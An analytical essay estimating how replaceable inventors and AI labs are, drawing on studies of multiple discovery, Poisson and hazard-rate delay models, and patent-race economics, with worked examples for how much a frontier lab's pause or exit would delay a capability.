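Much of the spread comes from how strict the definition is. The 0.02% and the 8% both describe ordinary US patents from around the same years, so the importance of the inventions can't explain why one is nearly 400 times the other. An interference required two applicants to claim almost the same thing at almost the same time, while a novelty rejection could go to someone who applied years later and had even read the first patent. The time limits in the other counts also vary, from a short one in the protein count to none in Potter's.

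Leaving out vague early ideas lowers Potter's rate only from 55% to 38%, so they explain just part of why it is high. His inventions also mattered more, and important problems attract more people. The best evidence for this again comes from proteins. In a companion study, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations a paper on each protein would receive, using only what scientists could have known before starting work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. Clancy reports that proteins with more predicted citations attracted more teams, and that the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Hill and Stein introduce the subject in a policy brief for SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

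Other studies also suggest, though less clearly, that independent teams are more likely to duplicate important work. Papers on proteins that two teams solved at the same time received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to have been beaten to a result. Patent examiners also cited valuable patents more often than less valuable ones when rejecting later applications.

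Part of the gap may also come from better records. Potter chose his period partly because historians have documented it well, and he notes that hardly anyone writes about lesser inventions. If three people independently invented a better door hinge and only one was recorded, that person would look like a sole inventor today. But the Protein Data Bank keeps the same records for obscure proteins as for famous ones, and more teams still work on the promising ones. Importance therefore has an effect, though nobody has worked out how much of Potter's 38% is due to it.

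### Importance that people can see beforehand

People crowd into problems they expect to matter, so a problem whose importance becomes clear only after it is solved attracts few rivals. Clancy concludes that progress is most fragile here. He thinks the main lines of science and technology have plenty of backup, but that most individual papers and patents, if erased, might not be repeated for two decades. Usually that would do little harm. The exceptions are ideas that look minor at first and turn out to be important. If someone working on such an idea gives up, there may be nobody else to pursue it. Karikó and Weissman's work on modified mRNA, which funders were reluctant to support, fits this description well.

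Potter partly disagrees. His list includes both inventions that people wanted badly at the time, such as the miner's safety lamp, and discoveries whose importance became clear only later, such as electrical induction. Since the overall rate is still high, he suspects the risk of missing an important idea is small. He considers this weak evidence until someone sorts the inventions into the two kinds and compares them, which he expects would be very difficult.

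It does seem weak, because an average can hide a large difference. Suppose half the inventions on the list were obviously important beforehand and 66% of those were multiples, while only 10% of the other half were (the numbers are made up). The average would still be 38%. The list also leaves out everything that nobody had invented by 1970. An idea with only one or two people working on it is more likely to be missing, so the list will contain too few such ideas. Clancy's view is more convincing for this reason, although he has no measured rate for them either.

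In AI, the distinction separates capabilities from many of the methods behind them. Everyone in the industry can see that a system able to do a week of programming unsupervised would be valuable, and several labs are trying to build one. But a small change to the training process that later makes such a system possible might have interested only three people at first. A lab's departure could therefore have little direct effect on progress toward the capability but a large effect on the discovery of the methods, and finding those methods later could delay the capability too.

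None of these studies includes AI models, so applying their rates to AI advances takes judgment. For a capability that several labs openly want, Potter's 38% is the most sensible starting point. It may be too low, since frontier labs watch each other closely and often pursue the same goals. But it may be too high if the replacement must arrive within a year. It may also be too high because a frontier model takes far more money than the workshop and few assistants that a nineteenth-century inventor often needed to compete.

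| What the researchers counted | Rate | Main bias | AI advance it could stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent interferences (Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds) | 0.02% of successful applications | Far too low, because most rivals never reach a ruling | Two labs claiming the same narrow technique at the same time |
| Scientists beaten on a current project (Hagstrom) | About 2.5% of projects | Scientists judged the match themselves | An ordinary research paper |
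| Protein structures that two teams finished within months (Hill and Stein) | About 2.5 to 3% | Leaves out rivals who were further behind | A well-defined technical problem with one right answer |
| New keywords in one field (Painter and colleagues) | 5.6%, or perhaps 2 to 3% after removing shared authors | The same word can stand for different ideas | Bringing an established method into AI from another field |
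| Patents that block a later application (Cotropia and Schwartz, adjusted by Clancy) | Up to about 8% a decade | Includes some copying, but omits people who searched first and gave up | A routine component that another team later rebuilds |
| Historic inventions with a parallel success or near-success (Potter) | 38% | No time limit, and only famous cases | A major capability that several labs are openly pursuing |
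| Historic inventions with any parallel effort (Potter) | 55% | Includes ideas that nobody built | A rival having the idea for such a capability, or trying to build it |
| Ideas whose importance became clear only later | Not measured | Missed ideas leave no record | An obscure training method that later proves essential |

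## From a frequency to a delay

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter found a parallel success or near-success for 72 of 190 famous inventions, or 38%. Some rivals finished within a year of each other and others decades apart, so we can't estimate from the 38% alone how long the world would have waited for a replacement. We also need to know the chance that a particular inventor had a rival and how fast the rivals were working.

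### Counting inventors instead of inventions

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a model in which the number of people who make a discovery is random. If many people could make it, each with a small and independent chance of succeeding, the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average number of successes, *m*. The probability that nobody succeeds is e^(−m), and the probability that exactly one person does is m × e^(−m). If two or more people succeed, the discovery is a multiple.

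The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, the summaries of his own papers, that this model predicts almost all the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. In a second study, of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, he compared three explanations and found that chance did best, followed by the spirit of the times and then individual genius.

Potter could only list inventions that somebody made, so we fit the model to those and ignore the cases in which nobody succeeded. Among inventions that somebody made, the share of multiples is 1 − m/(e^m − 1), which equals 72 out of 190 when m is about 0.89. The model can then fill in numbers that Potter did not count:

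| Successful inventors per invention | Inventions | Inventors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 133 | 0 |
| One | 118 | 118 |
| Two | 52 | 105 |
| Three or more | 20 | 64 |

If we remove the first inventor of each of the 190 inventions, 72 (38%) would still have been made, because somebody else also succeeded. But the model has about 287 inventors, and 169 of them (59%) had a rival who made the same invention. The formula 1 − e^(−m), the chance that at least one other person succeeds, gives the 59% directly.

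The two percentages differ because an invention with three inventors counts once among inventions but three times among inventors. So the 38% is the right figure for a lab we know would have been first, and the 59% is the right one for a lab that would have succeeded at some point, when we don't know whether it would have been first.

The model also implies that inventors missed 133 possible inventions. Simonton reached a similar conclusion from the older lists. He thinks discoveries are improbable enough to leave "a large proportion of total failures", and that luck plays too big a part for either inevitability or great genius to explain progress. The 133 is the least reliable number in the table, though, because nobody can count inventions that nobody made. Simonton also suspects that historians have missed many multiples, especially those with only a few discoverers. If so, the true m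 is higher and inventors are more replaceable than the table suggests.

In 1963 Merton asked how many scientists must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely, and when adding another stops being worthwhile. He left the question open, but the same model helps with it. If five equal teams together average 0.89 successes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59%. With four teams it is 51%, and with one it is 16%. The fifth team adds half as much as the first, but it still helps. Merton made this point against people who thought all but one of the discoverers of a multiple were superfluous.

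### Crowded problems and neglected ones

The Poisson model uses the same m for every invention, although some problems attract many people and others only one. Stainless steel suggests this may be a problem. It reportedly had seven successful inventors, but on the fitted curve, a list like Potter's would have only about a 1% chance of including any invention with seven or more.

Li and colleagues found this pattern much more widely when they compared the Poisson curve with four sets of multiples: Merton's 264, another 1,434 that Simonton gathered by hand over a decade, 880 from the Protein Data Bank, and 624 that they identified among journal articles with the help of a language model. In all four, discoveries with many discoverers are rare, but much more common than the Poisson model predicts. Simonton could still get a good fit to Merton's list because most multiples have two or three discoverers,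 and a curve that gets those right will match nearly all the data even if it fails for the few with seven or nine.

The long tail doesn't affect the 38%, which is a direct count, but it changes the 59%. The Poisson fit gives each multiple 2.3 inventors on average. If the true average were four, 288 inventors would have had rivals and 118 would not, so the share with a rival would be 71%. The long tail also makes any average a worse guide to a single case. If five labs are known to be working on a capability, that count is better evidence of how crowded the capability is than the average for inventions.

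Li and colleagues conclude, as Merton did, that breakthroughs are inevitable. The long tail doesn't seem to support this. If a fixed number of scientists concentrate on some problems, fewer are left for the others, and more discoveries will depend on one person or not be made at all.

Their fourth dataset also assumes, questionably, that two papers which displace the same earlier paper are equivalent. They checked whether each displacing paper was in the same field as the paper it displaced. The two shared a field label 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% when labels were assigned at random. But there are only 292 labels, and one like "molecular biology" covers thousands of separate problems. The check also compares each new paper with the old one, but we need to know whether the two new papers resemble each other.

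Some of their cases do hold up. Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 built on the same paper by Kurt Gödel to show that no general method can decide whether a mathematical statement is valid. In 1953, Watson and Crick rejected Pauling and Corey's three-stranded model of DNA in favour of a double helix, as did Franklin and Gosling. These two teams probably shouldn't count as independent, though, because Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's results.

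Other pairs of old and new papers in their tables are less reassuring. The 1995 report of a planet orbiting a sun-like star displaced a survey of how many such stars have companion stars. A better survey could have displaced the older one without finding any planets. A 1992 paper on a new family of porous materials displaced a general work on adsorption and porosity, which could have been the main reference for many unrelated papers.

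The measure can miss breakthroughs too. In 2017, *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but its displacement score is 0.03. Li and colleagues required a score above 0.2, so by their standard it isn't a breakthrough. The long tail still looks solid, because it appears in three datasets that don't rely on displacement.

### How long an abandoned idea would wait

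To convert a probability into a waiting time, we have to assign it a period. Clancy imagines a researcher whose project takes a year and faces a 2 to 3% chance that somebody else will publish the idea during that year. Suppose the researcher gives up and the yearly chance stays the same. The probability that nobody has published the idea after 20 years is then 67% at the lower rate (0.98^20) and 54% at the higher one (0.97^20). For an important idea with a 10% chance each year, it is 12% (0.9^20).

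These rates correspond to average waits of 50, 33 and 10 years, so even an idea that attracts several times the usual interest could take a decade to reappear. Clancy thinks the 2 to 3% is generous, because many projects take longer than a year. If that chance applies to each two-year period instead, 74 to 82% of abandoned ideas would still not have reappeared after 20 years.

Clancy names two weak points in the calculation. The yearly chance may not be constant, since it could rise as people learn more about the surrounding area, or fall as the field moves on to other things. Ideas also differ in how many people are looking for them. As a made-up example, suppose half of all ideas have a 5% yearly chance of being found and the other half have none. If every idea had the average chance of 2.5%, then 60% of ideas would still be unfound after 20 years. In the mixed case, 68% would be, because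 the second half are never found.

The same method could turn Potter's 38% into a delay if we knew what period it covered. If the rivals' chance of success was constant over time, the average wait for a replacement would be about 2.1 times that period. The wait would be about four years if 38% of first inventors had a rival who finished within two years of them, and 42 years if the period were 20 years. Someone who wants a delay from his list would have to collect the dates.

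### Several labs searching at once

For a frontier AI capability, we usually know roughly which labs are competing, so we can work from their hazard rates instead. We assume that each lab's hazard rate is constant and independent of any other lab's progress or absence.

1. Add up all the labs' hazard rates and call the total H. The expected wait until some lab succeeds is W = 1/H.
2. Let *s* be the hazard share of the lab that might leave, which is its own hazard rate divided by H. This is also its chance of being first.
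3. Without that lab, the total falls to H × (1 − s), so the expected wait rises to W/(1 − s).
4. The average delay is the difference between the two waits, W/(1 − s) − W, which simplifies to **W × s/(1 − s)**.

With five equal labs, s is 0.2. If the expected wait is 12 months, removing one lab raises it to 15 months, an average delay of three months.

Those three months are an average of two outcomes. Four times out of five, another lab would have been first anyway, so there is no delay. One time in five, the absent lab would have been first. The other four labs would then need another 15 months on average, because a constant hazard rate means that their past effort has brought them no closer. One-fifth of 15 months is three months. The 15-month wait also varies widely. Half of such waits would end within about 10 months, and one in ten would last nearly three years or more.

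| Hazard share of the absent lab | Average delay | Average delay if it would have been first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 months | 13.3 months |
| 20% | 3 months | 15 months |
| 33% | 6 months | 18 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 24 months |
| 80% | 48 months | 60 months |

All the rows assume a one-year wait when every lab takes part. The average delay rises faster than the hazard share, so, as with the vaccines, we can't add up the effects of single departures to get the effect of several. If two of the five equal labs leave, the average delay is eight months, and if three leave, it is 18 months.

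Having many rivals doesn't guarantee a short delay either. Potter notes that inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831. Suppose 30 equal inventors faced an expected wait of 45 years. Each would have a hazard share of only 3%, but removing one would still lengthen the wait by about 19 months on average, six times as much as removing one of the five labs.

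The formula also gives each remaining lab's chance of winning in the absent lab's place, which is proportional to its own hazard rate. If three labs remain, with hazard rates of 3%, 2% and 1% a month, they would win a half, a third and a sixth of the races the absent lab would have won. This matters for Anthropic's worry that a pause would hand the lead to less careful developers. If the least careful lab has the 1% rate, it would win only a sixth of those races.

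A temporary pause causes a shorter average delay than a permanent departure. If the lab returns with its old hazard rate, the average delay is the delay from a permanent departure multiplied by the chance that another lab succeeds during the pause. If one of five equal labs pauses for six months, that chance is 33%, so the average delay is about one month.

These results all assume that the other labs' hazard rates stay the same when one lab leaves, though in practice the remaining labs might speed up or slow down.

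### Labs that advance steadily

A constant hazard rate suits a search for a single missing idea, where a lab that has failed for two years may be no closer than one that started yesterday. It suits a long engineering project less well. If each lab has to complete a series of steps and the labs all move at about the same speed, the leader will stay ahead. If the leader drops out, the next lab reaches each capability when it would have anyway, so the delay equals the follower lag.

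For example, if the leader is three months ahead, its departure delays every capability by three months. If any other lab leaves, there is no delay. The follower lag also limits how long a pause by the leader can delay a capability. If the leader pauses for two months, the capability arrives two months late and the leader still gets there first. If it pauses for six months, the second lab gets there first, and the capability arrives three months late.

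A lag measured today could underestimate the lag for later capabilities if the leader is also progressing faster. Suppose two labs start together and the follower always needs 10% more time. If the leader takes 10 months to reach a capability, the follower reaches it one month later, and if the leader takes 40 months, the follower reaches it four months later. If the follower depends on the leader's results, the lag also underestimates how much later the capability would arrive without the leader.

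Both models are special cases of one rule. The average delay is the chance that the absent lab would have been first, multiplied by its average lead over the next lab when it wins. Five equal labs give 20% × 15 months, and a steady leader gives 100% × 3 months. Both come to three months, but the delay is always three months with a steady leader, while with five equal labs it is usually nothing and occasionally several years. A lab that hopes to gain a fixed amount of time for safety research would therefore care which model is closer to the truth.

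### Gaps between real rivals

The models predict different patterns of winners and margins. With five equal labs and constant hazard rates, the winner of one race would have a 1 in 625 chance of winning the next four as well. A tenth of the gaps between winner and runner-up would be shorter than seven weeks, and another tenth would be nearly three years or longer. With steady progress, the same lab would win every time, by about the same margin.

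The time between independent discoveries has varied widely. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* dates the electron microscope to 1931 for a team in Berlin and 1932 for Reinhold Rüdenberg. But 35 years passed before anyone else reached Mendel's results, and 28 before anyone else reached the branching process.

This spread fits the constant-hazard model better than a fixed lag, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the cases come from very different fields. Even if each field had its own fixed lag, mixing fields would produce both short and long gaps. Comparing many races within one field would be a fairer test.

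The Protein Data Bank includes a race between teams at Irvine and Leiden. Under a fixed-lag model, Leiden's head start would have put it about seven months ahead at the finish, but it finished a week behind Irvine. This race shows that a large lead can disappear even when both teams use standard methods on a well-defined problem, though a single race can't show how often that happens.

Data on commercial products give longer gaps. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured the time between the first sale of a new product and the arrival of competitors for 46 major innovations. This gap averaged almost 33 years around 1900 and 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986. Using the later figure, removing a company that was certain to be first would delay the product by 3.4 years, if competitors still arrived when they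 otherwise would have. If the company had only a 20% chance of being first, and the gap was the same whenever it won, the average delay would be about eight months.

But without the pioneer, competitors would probably have entered the market at different dates. Many of them could study the first product and see that customers wanted it, so without it they might have taken longer than 3.4 years. Patents could have had the opposite effect, by keeping out a competitor that was ready to sell much earlier. The measured gap combines the two effects, and we can't tell from the average which was larger. The gap fell from 33 years to 3.4, so an old lag is a poor guide to a new industry. We also can't safely extend the trend to AI, because the data end in 1986 and cover many kinds of products.

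Neither model fits all of this evidence. The hazard-share formula is the better starting point when a capability depends on a missing idea, and the follower lag is better when several labs already know what to do and mainly need more computing power and time. A large advance may need both a new idea and more computing power and time, in which case the estimator can calculate the delay under each model and see how much the two differ.

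### Communities that stopped talking

Both models assume that the remaining teams don't need the absent one. The First World War and the Cold War help test that assumption, because each side had to manage without most of the other's new work.

During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and conferences with speakers from both sides largely stopped. In a comparison of paper titles that Clancy describes, American papers before 1914 were about as similar to their closest matches from Germany and its allies as to their closest American ones. The two sides' topics grew less similar during the war. This stopped when the journals began to arrive again, but the topics didn't fully converge.

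If the two sides had been working through the same problems independently, their topics should have stayed close. The drift suggests that scientists get some of their problems from each other, so losing one group makes the others less likely to find what it would have found. In the hazard model, the remaining rates would fall and the delay would be longer than the formula predicts. New wartime priorities probably don't explain all of the drift, because scientists' papers moved further from enemy papers than from those of their allies, who were also at war.

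From the 1930s, the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov built up a school of mathematicians at Moscow State University. His student Vladimir Arnold solved a famous problem posed by David Hilbert and later started the field of symplectic topology. Borjas and Doran, whom Clancy quotes, argue that American mathematicians did far less in these areas than the size of their community would suggest, because they had nobody like Kolmogorov and Arnold. When the isolation of Soviet mathematics ended, the share of American citations going to Soviet papers rose sharply.

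Suppose two sides are completely separated for 40 years, and one makes discoveries evenly over that time while the other has a constant chance of finding each one. At Clancy's lower rates of 2 to 3% a year, the other side would still lack 58 to 69% of the discoveries at the end. At Clancy's higher rate of 10% a year, it would lack 23%. Clancy likewise expects that at the lower rates most Soviet ideas would have been unknown in the United States. The real separation was only partial, and Borjas and Doran did not count how many Soviet results had American counterparts, so we can't tell from their evidence which rate is closer.

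These cases also involve losing far more than one team. When the Soviet Union was cut off, American mathematicians lost contact with a whole national community, including schools that had no equivalent in the United States. A frontier lab's competitors have much more in common with it, and they would still have everything it had already published. The isolation studies are therefore better evidence that rivals depend on each other than they are evidence of how long losing one lab would delay a capability.

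Clancy suggests taking the 100 most-cited Soviet mathematics papers that did not reach the West and checking how many had an American counterpart. Dates for both versions would also give the time between them.

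## Whether rivals speed up or slow down when one drops out

The hazard-share formula holds the remaining labs' effort fixed, but they might increase it because the prize has become easier to win, or reduce it because they face one fewer competitor. If each remaining lab multiplies its hazard rate by *k*, the average delay is W × (1/(k(1 − s)) − 1), where W is the expected wait with every lab taking part and *s* is the absent lab's hazard share. With five equal labs, each of the other four would have to raise its hazard rate by 25% (*k* = 1.25) to eliminate the delay.

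Economists have studied this response with models called patent races, in which firms spend money to be first to an innovation and the winner receives most or all of the reward. In one standard model k is above 1, and in another it is below 1, because of a single assumption about when firms pay for their research.

### Paying at the start or paying until someone wins

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumes that *n* identical firms each pay a lump sum *x* at the start, which gives them a constant hazard rate of success, h(x). Paying more raises the rate, though each extra dollar eventually adds less. The first firm to succeed wins a prize worth V, and the others get nothing.

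Let *a* be the combined hazard rate of a firm's rivals and *r* the discount rate, which makes a prize worth less the later it comes. The firm's expected profit is:

V × h(x)/(a + h(x) + r) − x

If r is zero, the fraction is just the firm's hazard share, which is its chance of winning. (Loury treats the prize as a stream of income and divides by r to get its value today. V here is that value.) The firm raises its lump sum until another dollar would add only a dollar to its expected winnings:

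V × h′(x) × (a + r)/(a + h(x) + r)² = 1

Here h′(x) is the extra hazard rate that one more dollar buys.

Lee and Wilde (1980) changed how firms pay in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*. Their firms pay a fixed cost, F, to enter, and then spend x a month until somebody wins. Expected profit becomes:

(V × h(x) − x)/(a + h(x) + r) − F

A firm's total bill now depends on how long the race lasts, so dividing x by a + h(x) + r turns monthly spending into an expected total. The condition for the best level of spending is:

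(a + r) × (V × h′(x) − 1) = h(x) − x × h′(x)

This is easier to interpret after some rearranging. Let Π be what the firm can expect to make by staying in the race, ignoring F because it has already paid that. The condition is then the same as:

h′(x) × (V − Π) = 1

In Loury's model, rivals give a firm a reason to hurry, since a slow firm can lose, but they also make it more likely that the firm will pay its lump sum and get nothing back. When several equal firms compete, the second effect is stronger. If a rival leaves, a large commitment is more likely to pay off, so each remaining firm commits more and k is above 1.

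A firm in Lee and Wilde's model risks less because it stops paying as soon as a rival wins. Its spending depends on V − Π, the value of winning now minus the value of staying in the race. With fewer rivals, a firm that doesn't win this month is more likely to win later, so Π is higher and the firm gains less by winning now. Each remaining firm therefore slows down, and k is below 1.

In all the models, losing a firm still delays the innovation on average. Even in Loury's model, the remaining firms make up only part of the loss, provided that when one firm spends more, the others don't cut their spending by even more.

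### A worked example

To see how much the disagreement matters, suppose that a firm's hazard rate h is the square root of its spending x, so that quadrupling its budget doubles its speed, and that there is no discounting. Then x = h² and h′(x) = 1/(2h). The n firms are identical, so each one's rivals have a combined hazard rate of a = (n − 1)h.

For Loury's model:

1. The condition for the best lump sum becomes V × (1/(2h)) × (n − 1)h/(nh)² = 1.
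2. This simplifies to V(n − 1)/(2n²h²) = 1, so each firm's rate is h = √(V(n − 1)/2)/n.
3. Together the n firms have a rate of √(V(n − 1)/2), which makes the expected wait √(2/(V(n − 1))).
4. Going from three firms to two multiplies the wait by √(2/1), or 1.41. Going from five to four multiplies it by √(4/3), or 1.15.

For Lee and Wilde's:

1. The condition for the best monthly spending becomes (n − 1)h × (V/(2h) − 1) = h/2.
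2. Solving for h gives V(n − 1)/(2n − 1).
3. The expected wait is 1/(nh), or (2n − 1)/(Vn(n − 1)).
4. Going from three firms to two raises the wait from 5/(6V) to 3/(2V), a factor of 1.8. Going from five to four raises it from 9/(20V) to 7/(12V), a factor of 1.30.

| Number of equal firms | Longer wait if nobody adjusts | Loury | Lee and Wilde |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 2 | 50% | 41% | 80% |
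| From 5 to 4 | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| From 10 to 9 | 11% | 6% | 12% |

If the expected wait with five labs is 12 months, losing one adds three months if the others keep the same pace. It adds 1.9 months in Loury's model and 3.6 in Lee and Wilde's, a difference of less than two months. The difference is larger with three labs, where losing one adds 5 months in Loury's model and 9.6 in Lee and Wilde's.

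The responses look small partly because extra spending adds so little speed in this example. When three firms become two, each remaining firm in Loury's model spends 12.5% more but becomes only 6% faster. In Lee and Wilde's model, each cuts its monthly spending by 31% and becomes 17% slower. If spending had even less effect on speed, with the hazard rate equal to the fourth root of spending, going from three firms to two would lengthen the wait by 46% in Loury's model and 63% in Lee and Wilde's. Both figures are closer than before to the 50% increase that would occur if neither remaining firm changed its spending. So it matters less which model is right in an industry where extra spending does little for speed.

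We can't extend the example to the case where one of the last two firms drops out. With no discounting, the remaining firm is sure to win eventually and has no reason to hurry, so it would spend as little as possible and the expected wait would have no limit. A real firm would want its money sooner, and including that preference as a positive discount rate makes the expected wait finite.

The models also assume that one firm's luck is unrelated to another's, an assumption that John Vickers criticises in an Oxford thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985). Rivals often face the same obstacles. If five labs all need the same kind of chip and nobody can make it yet, they will all be late. In the extreme case, identical firms with identical luck all finish on the same day, and removing one causes no delay. The percentages in the table are therefore probably too high for labs trying very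 similar approaches.

### Firms that can run several projects

Each firm in these models runs a single project. In *The Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms*, Sah and Stiglitz (1987) let each firm run any number of projects, and found conditions under which the number of firms does not affect how much research the industry does.

Suppose that when two firms both succeed, competition between them eliminates all the profit. An extra project then adds to a firm's profit only if every other project fails, including the firm's own. It doesn't matter which firm runs the other projects, so the total number worth running stays the same when a firm leaves. The remaining firms take on the projects it would have run, and the discovery is not delayed.

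Sah and Stiglitz's result that market innovation does not depend on the number of firms is the best theoretical case for treating a lab as fully replaceable, but it needs strong assumptions. The remaining firms must be able to think of the missing projects and staff them, which is easier for a standard engineering job than for an unusual idea. Iidaka (2000), in *A Note on the ‘Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms’*, disputes that the result holds as widely as Sah and Stiglitz claimed.

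### When a newcomer takes the empty place

The analysis so far assumes that no new firm replaces the one that drops out, but a departure creates an opening for one. Loury asked how many firms would join a race if anyone could. If spending has diminishing returns from the first dollar, a newcomer can always expect some profit, so there is no limit on the number of entrants. If a project has to reach a certain size before spending on it is effective, firms stop entering once expected profits fall to zero, so the number of entrants is finite.

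Whether the remaining rivals speed up or slow down, one firm's exit gives another a reason to enter. If the newcomer is as capable as the firm it replaces, the number of firms and the expected wait both return to what they were, so the long-run delay is close to zero.

The square-root example shows how expensive entry must be for this to fail. Before paying any entry cost, a firm in a race of n firms can expect a profit of V(n + 1)/(2n²) in Loury's model and V/(2n − 1) in Lee and Wilde's. If one of five firms leaves, a newcomer would bring the number back to five and could expect 12% of the prize in the first model or 11% in the second, so it would stay out if entry cost more than that. If there were originally three firms, the threshold would be 22% of the prize in the first model or 20% in the second.

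Entry can't cost less than 9 to 10% of the prize either, because a sixth firm could expect that share and would already have joined. If every firm faces the same entry cost, the cost must lie between these two thresholds, and a new firm will replace the one that dropped out. The place stays empty only if a newcomer has to pay more than the existing firms did. That could be because entry has become more expensive since they started, or because they already owned something a newcomer would have to build, such as a factory or a profitable business that pays for the research.

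Companies may stay out of a field because an incumbent would pre-empt them, even if they could afford to enter. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that under certain conditions a monopolist profits from pre-empting potential competitors. If such a firm withdrew, companies that had stayed out because of it might enter.

Newcomers also take time to become useful. Suppose one of five equal labs leaves a race expected to take 12 months, and its replacement needs two years to reach the same hazard rate. The other four have an 80% chance of finishing before the newcomer is ready. If they don't change their effort, the average delay is 2.4 months, compared with three months if nobody enters. Free entry therefore matters much more for capabilities that are a decade away than for the next one.

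### Intel without AMD

A lab that drops out usually leaves a market as well as a research race, and the two exits can have different effects. Dasgupta and Stiglitz concluded that competition in research increases innovation, but that competition to sell existing products reduces it relative to monopoly. A firm with fewer competitors can charge more, so it may have more to gain from a better product.

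Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, measured the combined effect for personal computer processors, 95% of which were sold by Intel and its smaller rival AMD. Their quarterly data from 1993 to 2004 include prices, sales, production costs, research budgets and scores on speed tests. Speed tests have an advantage over patent counts because they measure what customers were paying for.

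Intel never lost AMD as a competitor, so Goettler and Gordon built a model of the industry and removed AMD from it. Every quarter, each firm in the model sets a price and a research budget. Successful research makes a firm's processor 20% better, and spending more makes success more likely. The firm that is behind gets more progress from the same spending because it can learn from the leader. Customers decide whether to buy a new processor or keep the one they have. Goettler and Gordon set seven parameters so that the simulated industry matched 15 features of the real one, such as average prices and how often each firm improved its product. They ran 10,000 simulations with AMD and 10,000 without it.

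The best available processor improved in 59.9% of quarters with AMD present and would have improved in 62.4% without it, making innovation 4.2% faster. Over ten years, that would have meant one extra 20% improvement, or reaching the same speed about five months earlier. Customers would still have been worse off by about $12 billion a year, because the average price would have risen from $194 to $297.

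Intel speeds up without AMD in the model because processors last a long time. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases were replacements, so even a monopolist could only keep selling processors if they were clearly better than the ones people already owned. Without AMD, Intel could also charge a lot for them. The patent-race models leave this motive out because they have a single prize and nothing to sell afterwards.

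In the model, Intel without AMD would have spent $1.67 billion a quarter on research, twice what the two firms spent together when both were competing. That doubling made innovation only 4.2% faster, partly because of diminishing returns and partly because AMD got more out of each dollar. A remaining firm can therefore spend far more on research and still do little more than make up for the loss of a small, efficient rival.

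The direction of the result depends on the details of the industry. In other versions of the model, innovation was faster with two firms than with one:

- when new customers arrived quickly enough, so that Intel relied less on upgrades
- when customers cared a lot about quality and little about price
- when the firm behind could learn from the leader, but only 30 to 40% as easily as the data suggest
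- when the firms set prices without considering how today's sales would reduce tomorrow's

In the most favourable case, with moderate learning from the leader, two equal firms innovated 11% faster than a monopolist. But when Intel faced an exact copy of itself and learning was as easy as estimated from the data, intense price competition reduced the innovation rate to 50.1%. Removing the copy would have made innovation about 25% faster.

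We shouldn't read much into the 4.2% itself. AMD is present in every quarter of the data, so the result depends on the model correctly predicting how Intel would behave without it. The model puts Intel's innovation rate at 0.597 steps a quarter, while the real rate was 0.557, an error larger than the effect of removing AMD. A standard statistical test also rejects the model, which Goettler and Gordon consider typical for models of this kind. They also compared the real industry with one in which AMD had never existed, rather than one in which AMD left halfway through. The study is decent evidence that losing a weaker competitor can cause little or no delay, but much weaker evidence that the loss would speed up innovation.

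### Whether drug companies react at all

Both patent-race models assume that firms watch their rivals and adjust. Cockburn and Henderson (1994) tested this in *Racing to Invest?* with unusually detailed internal records of individual research programmes from ten major drug companies. They could therefore compare what different companies were doing about the same problem. Company-wide budgets wouldn't allow this comparison, because a company might increase its work on one disease while cutting work on another.

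The main difficulty is that companies often change their research spending at the same time without reacting to each other. If university scientists find a promising way to lower blood pressure, ten companies may all start spending on it in the same year. Cockburn and Henderson therefore adjusted for common responses to outside events before comparing the companies' spending. They found only a weak remaining correlation, and no support for the idea that companies match each other's changes in research spending.

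Cockburn and Henderson also found that companies' research was more productive when their rivals were getting results. If a rival's success simply used up an opportunity, it should make everyone else less productive. They interpret the finding as evidence that companies learn a lot from each other's research.

If companies hardly react to each other's spending, the remaining firms would keep their budgets about the same when one drops out, and the formula with fixed effort would give roughly the right delay. But if they learn from each other, losing one would make the same budgets less productive. For example, if each of four remaining firms became 5% slower because it could no longer learn from the fifth, the wait would rise by 32% instead of 25%. That increase is slightly larger than in Lee and Wilde's model, even though no firm has cut its spending.

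Cockburn and Henderson point out that their results can't rule out strategic behaviour, because different theories of competition predict almost every possible pattern. A weak average correlation between rivals' spending could also arise because some firms spend more when a rival does and others spend less. A correlation between a firm's productivity and its rivals' results doesn't prove that firms learn from each other, since an easy problem would help them all at once. Four drug companies helped fund the research, and they may have preferred a finding that their industry wasn't wasting money on races.

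Above all, the drug data are better evidence about how companies respond to ordinary changes in a rival's budget than about how they respond to its disappearance. A company that ignores a 10% change in a competitor's spending might still rethink its plans if the competitor shut down.

### Telling which model fits

The choice between the models depends on how much of their spending the remaining firms could still change after learning that a rival had left. In Loury's model, firms commit their spending knowing how many competitors they have. If a firm leaves after everyone has paid and the others can't spend more, their hazard rates stay the same, and the wait in a race that began with five firms rises by the full 25%. The 15% increase applies only if the others learn of the departure before they commit, or can add to their investment later.

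If firms pay month by month and can cut back at any time, the 30% from Lee and Wilde's model is the better guide. Firms in that model also choose a monthly budget only once, at the start, but because the hazard rate is constant, a firm that hasn't yet won is in the same position as on the first day. If it could choose again after a rival left, it would choose the budget that suits the smaller race. Vickers provides some support for using the model this way. He examined a more complicated model by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, in which firms can change their effort over time. When he discounted the prize as well as the costs, and allowed plenty of time, her model gave the same result as a special case of Lee and Wilde's.

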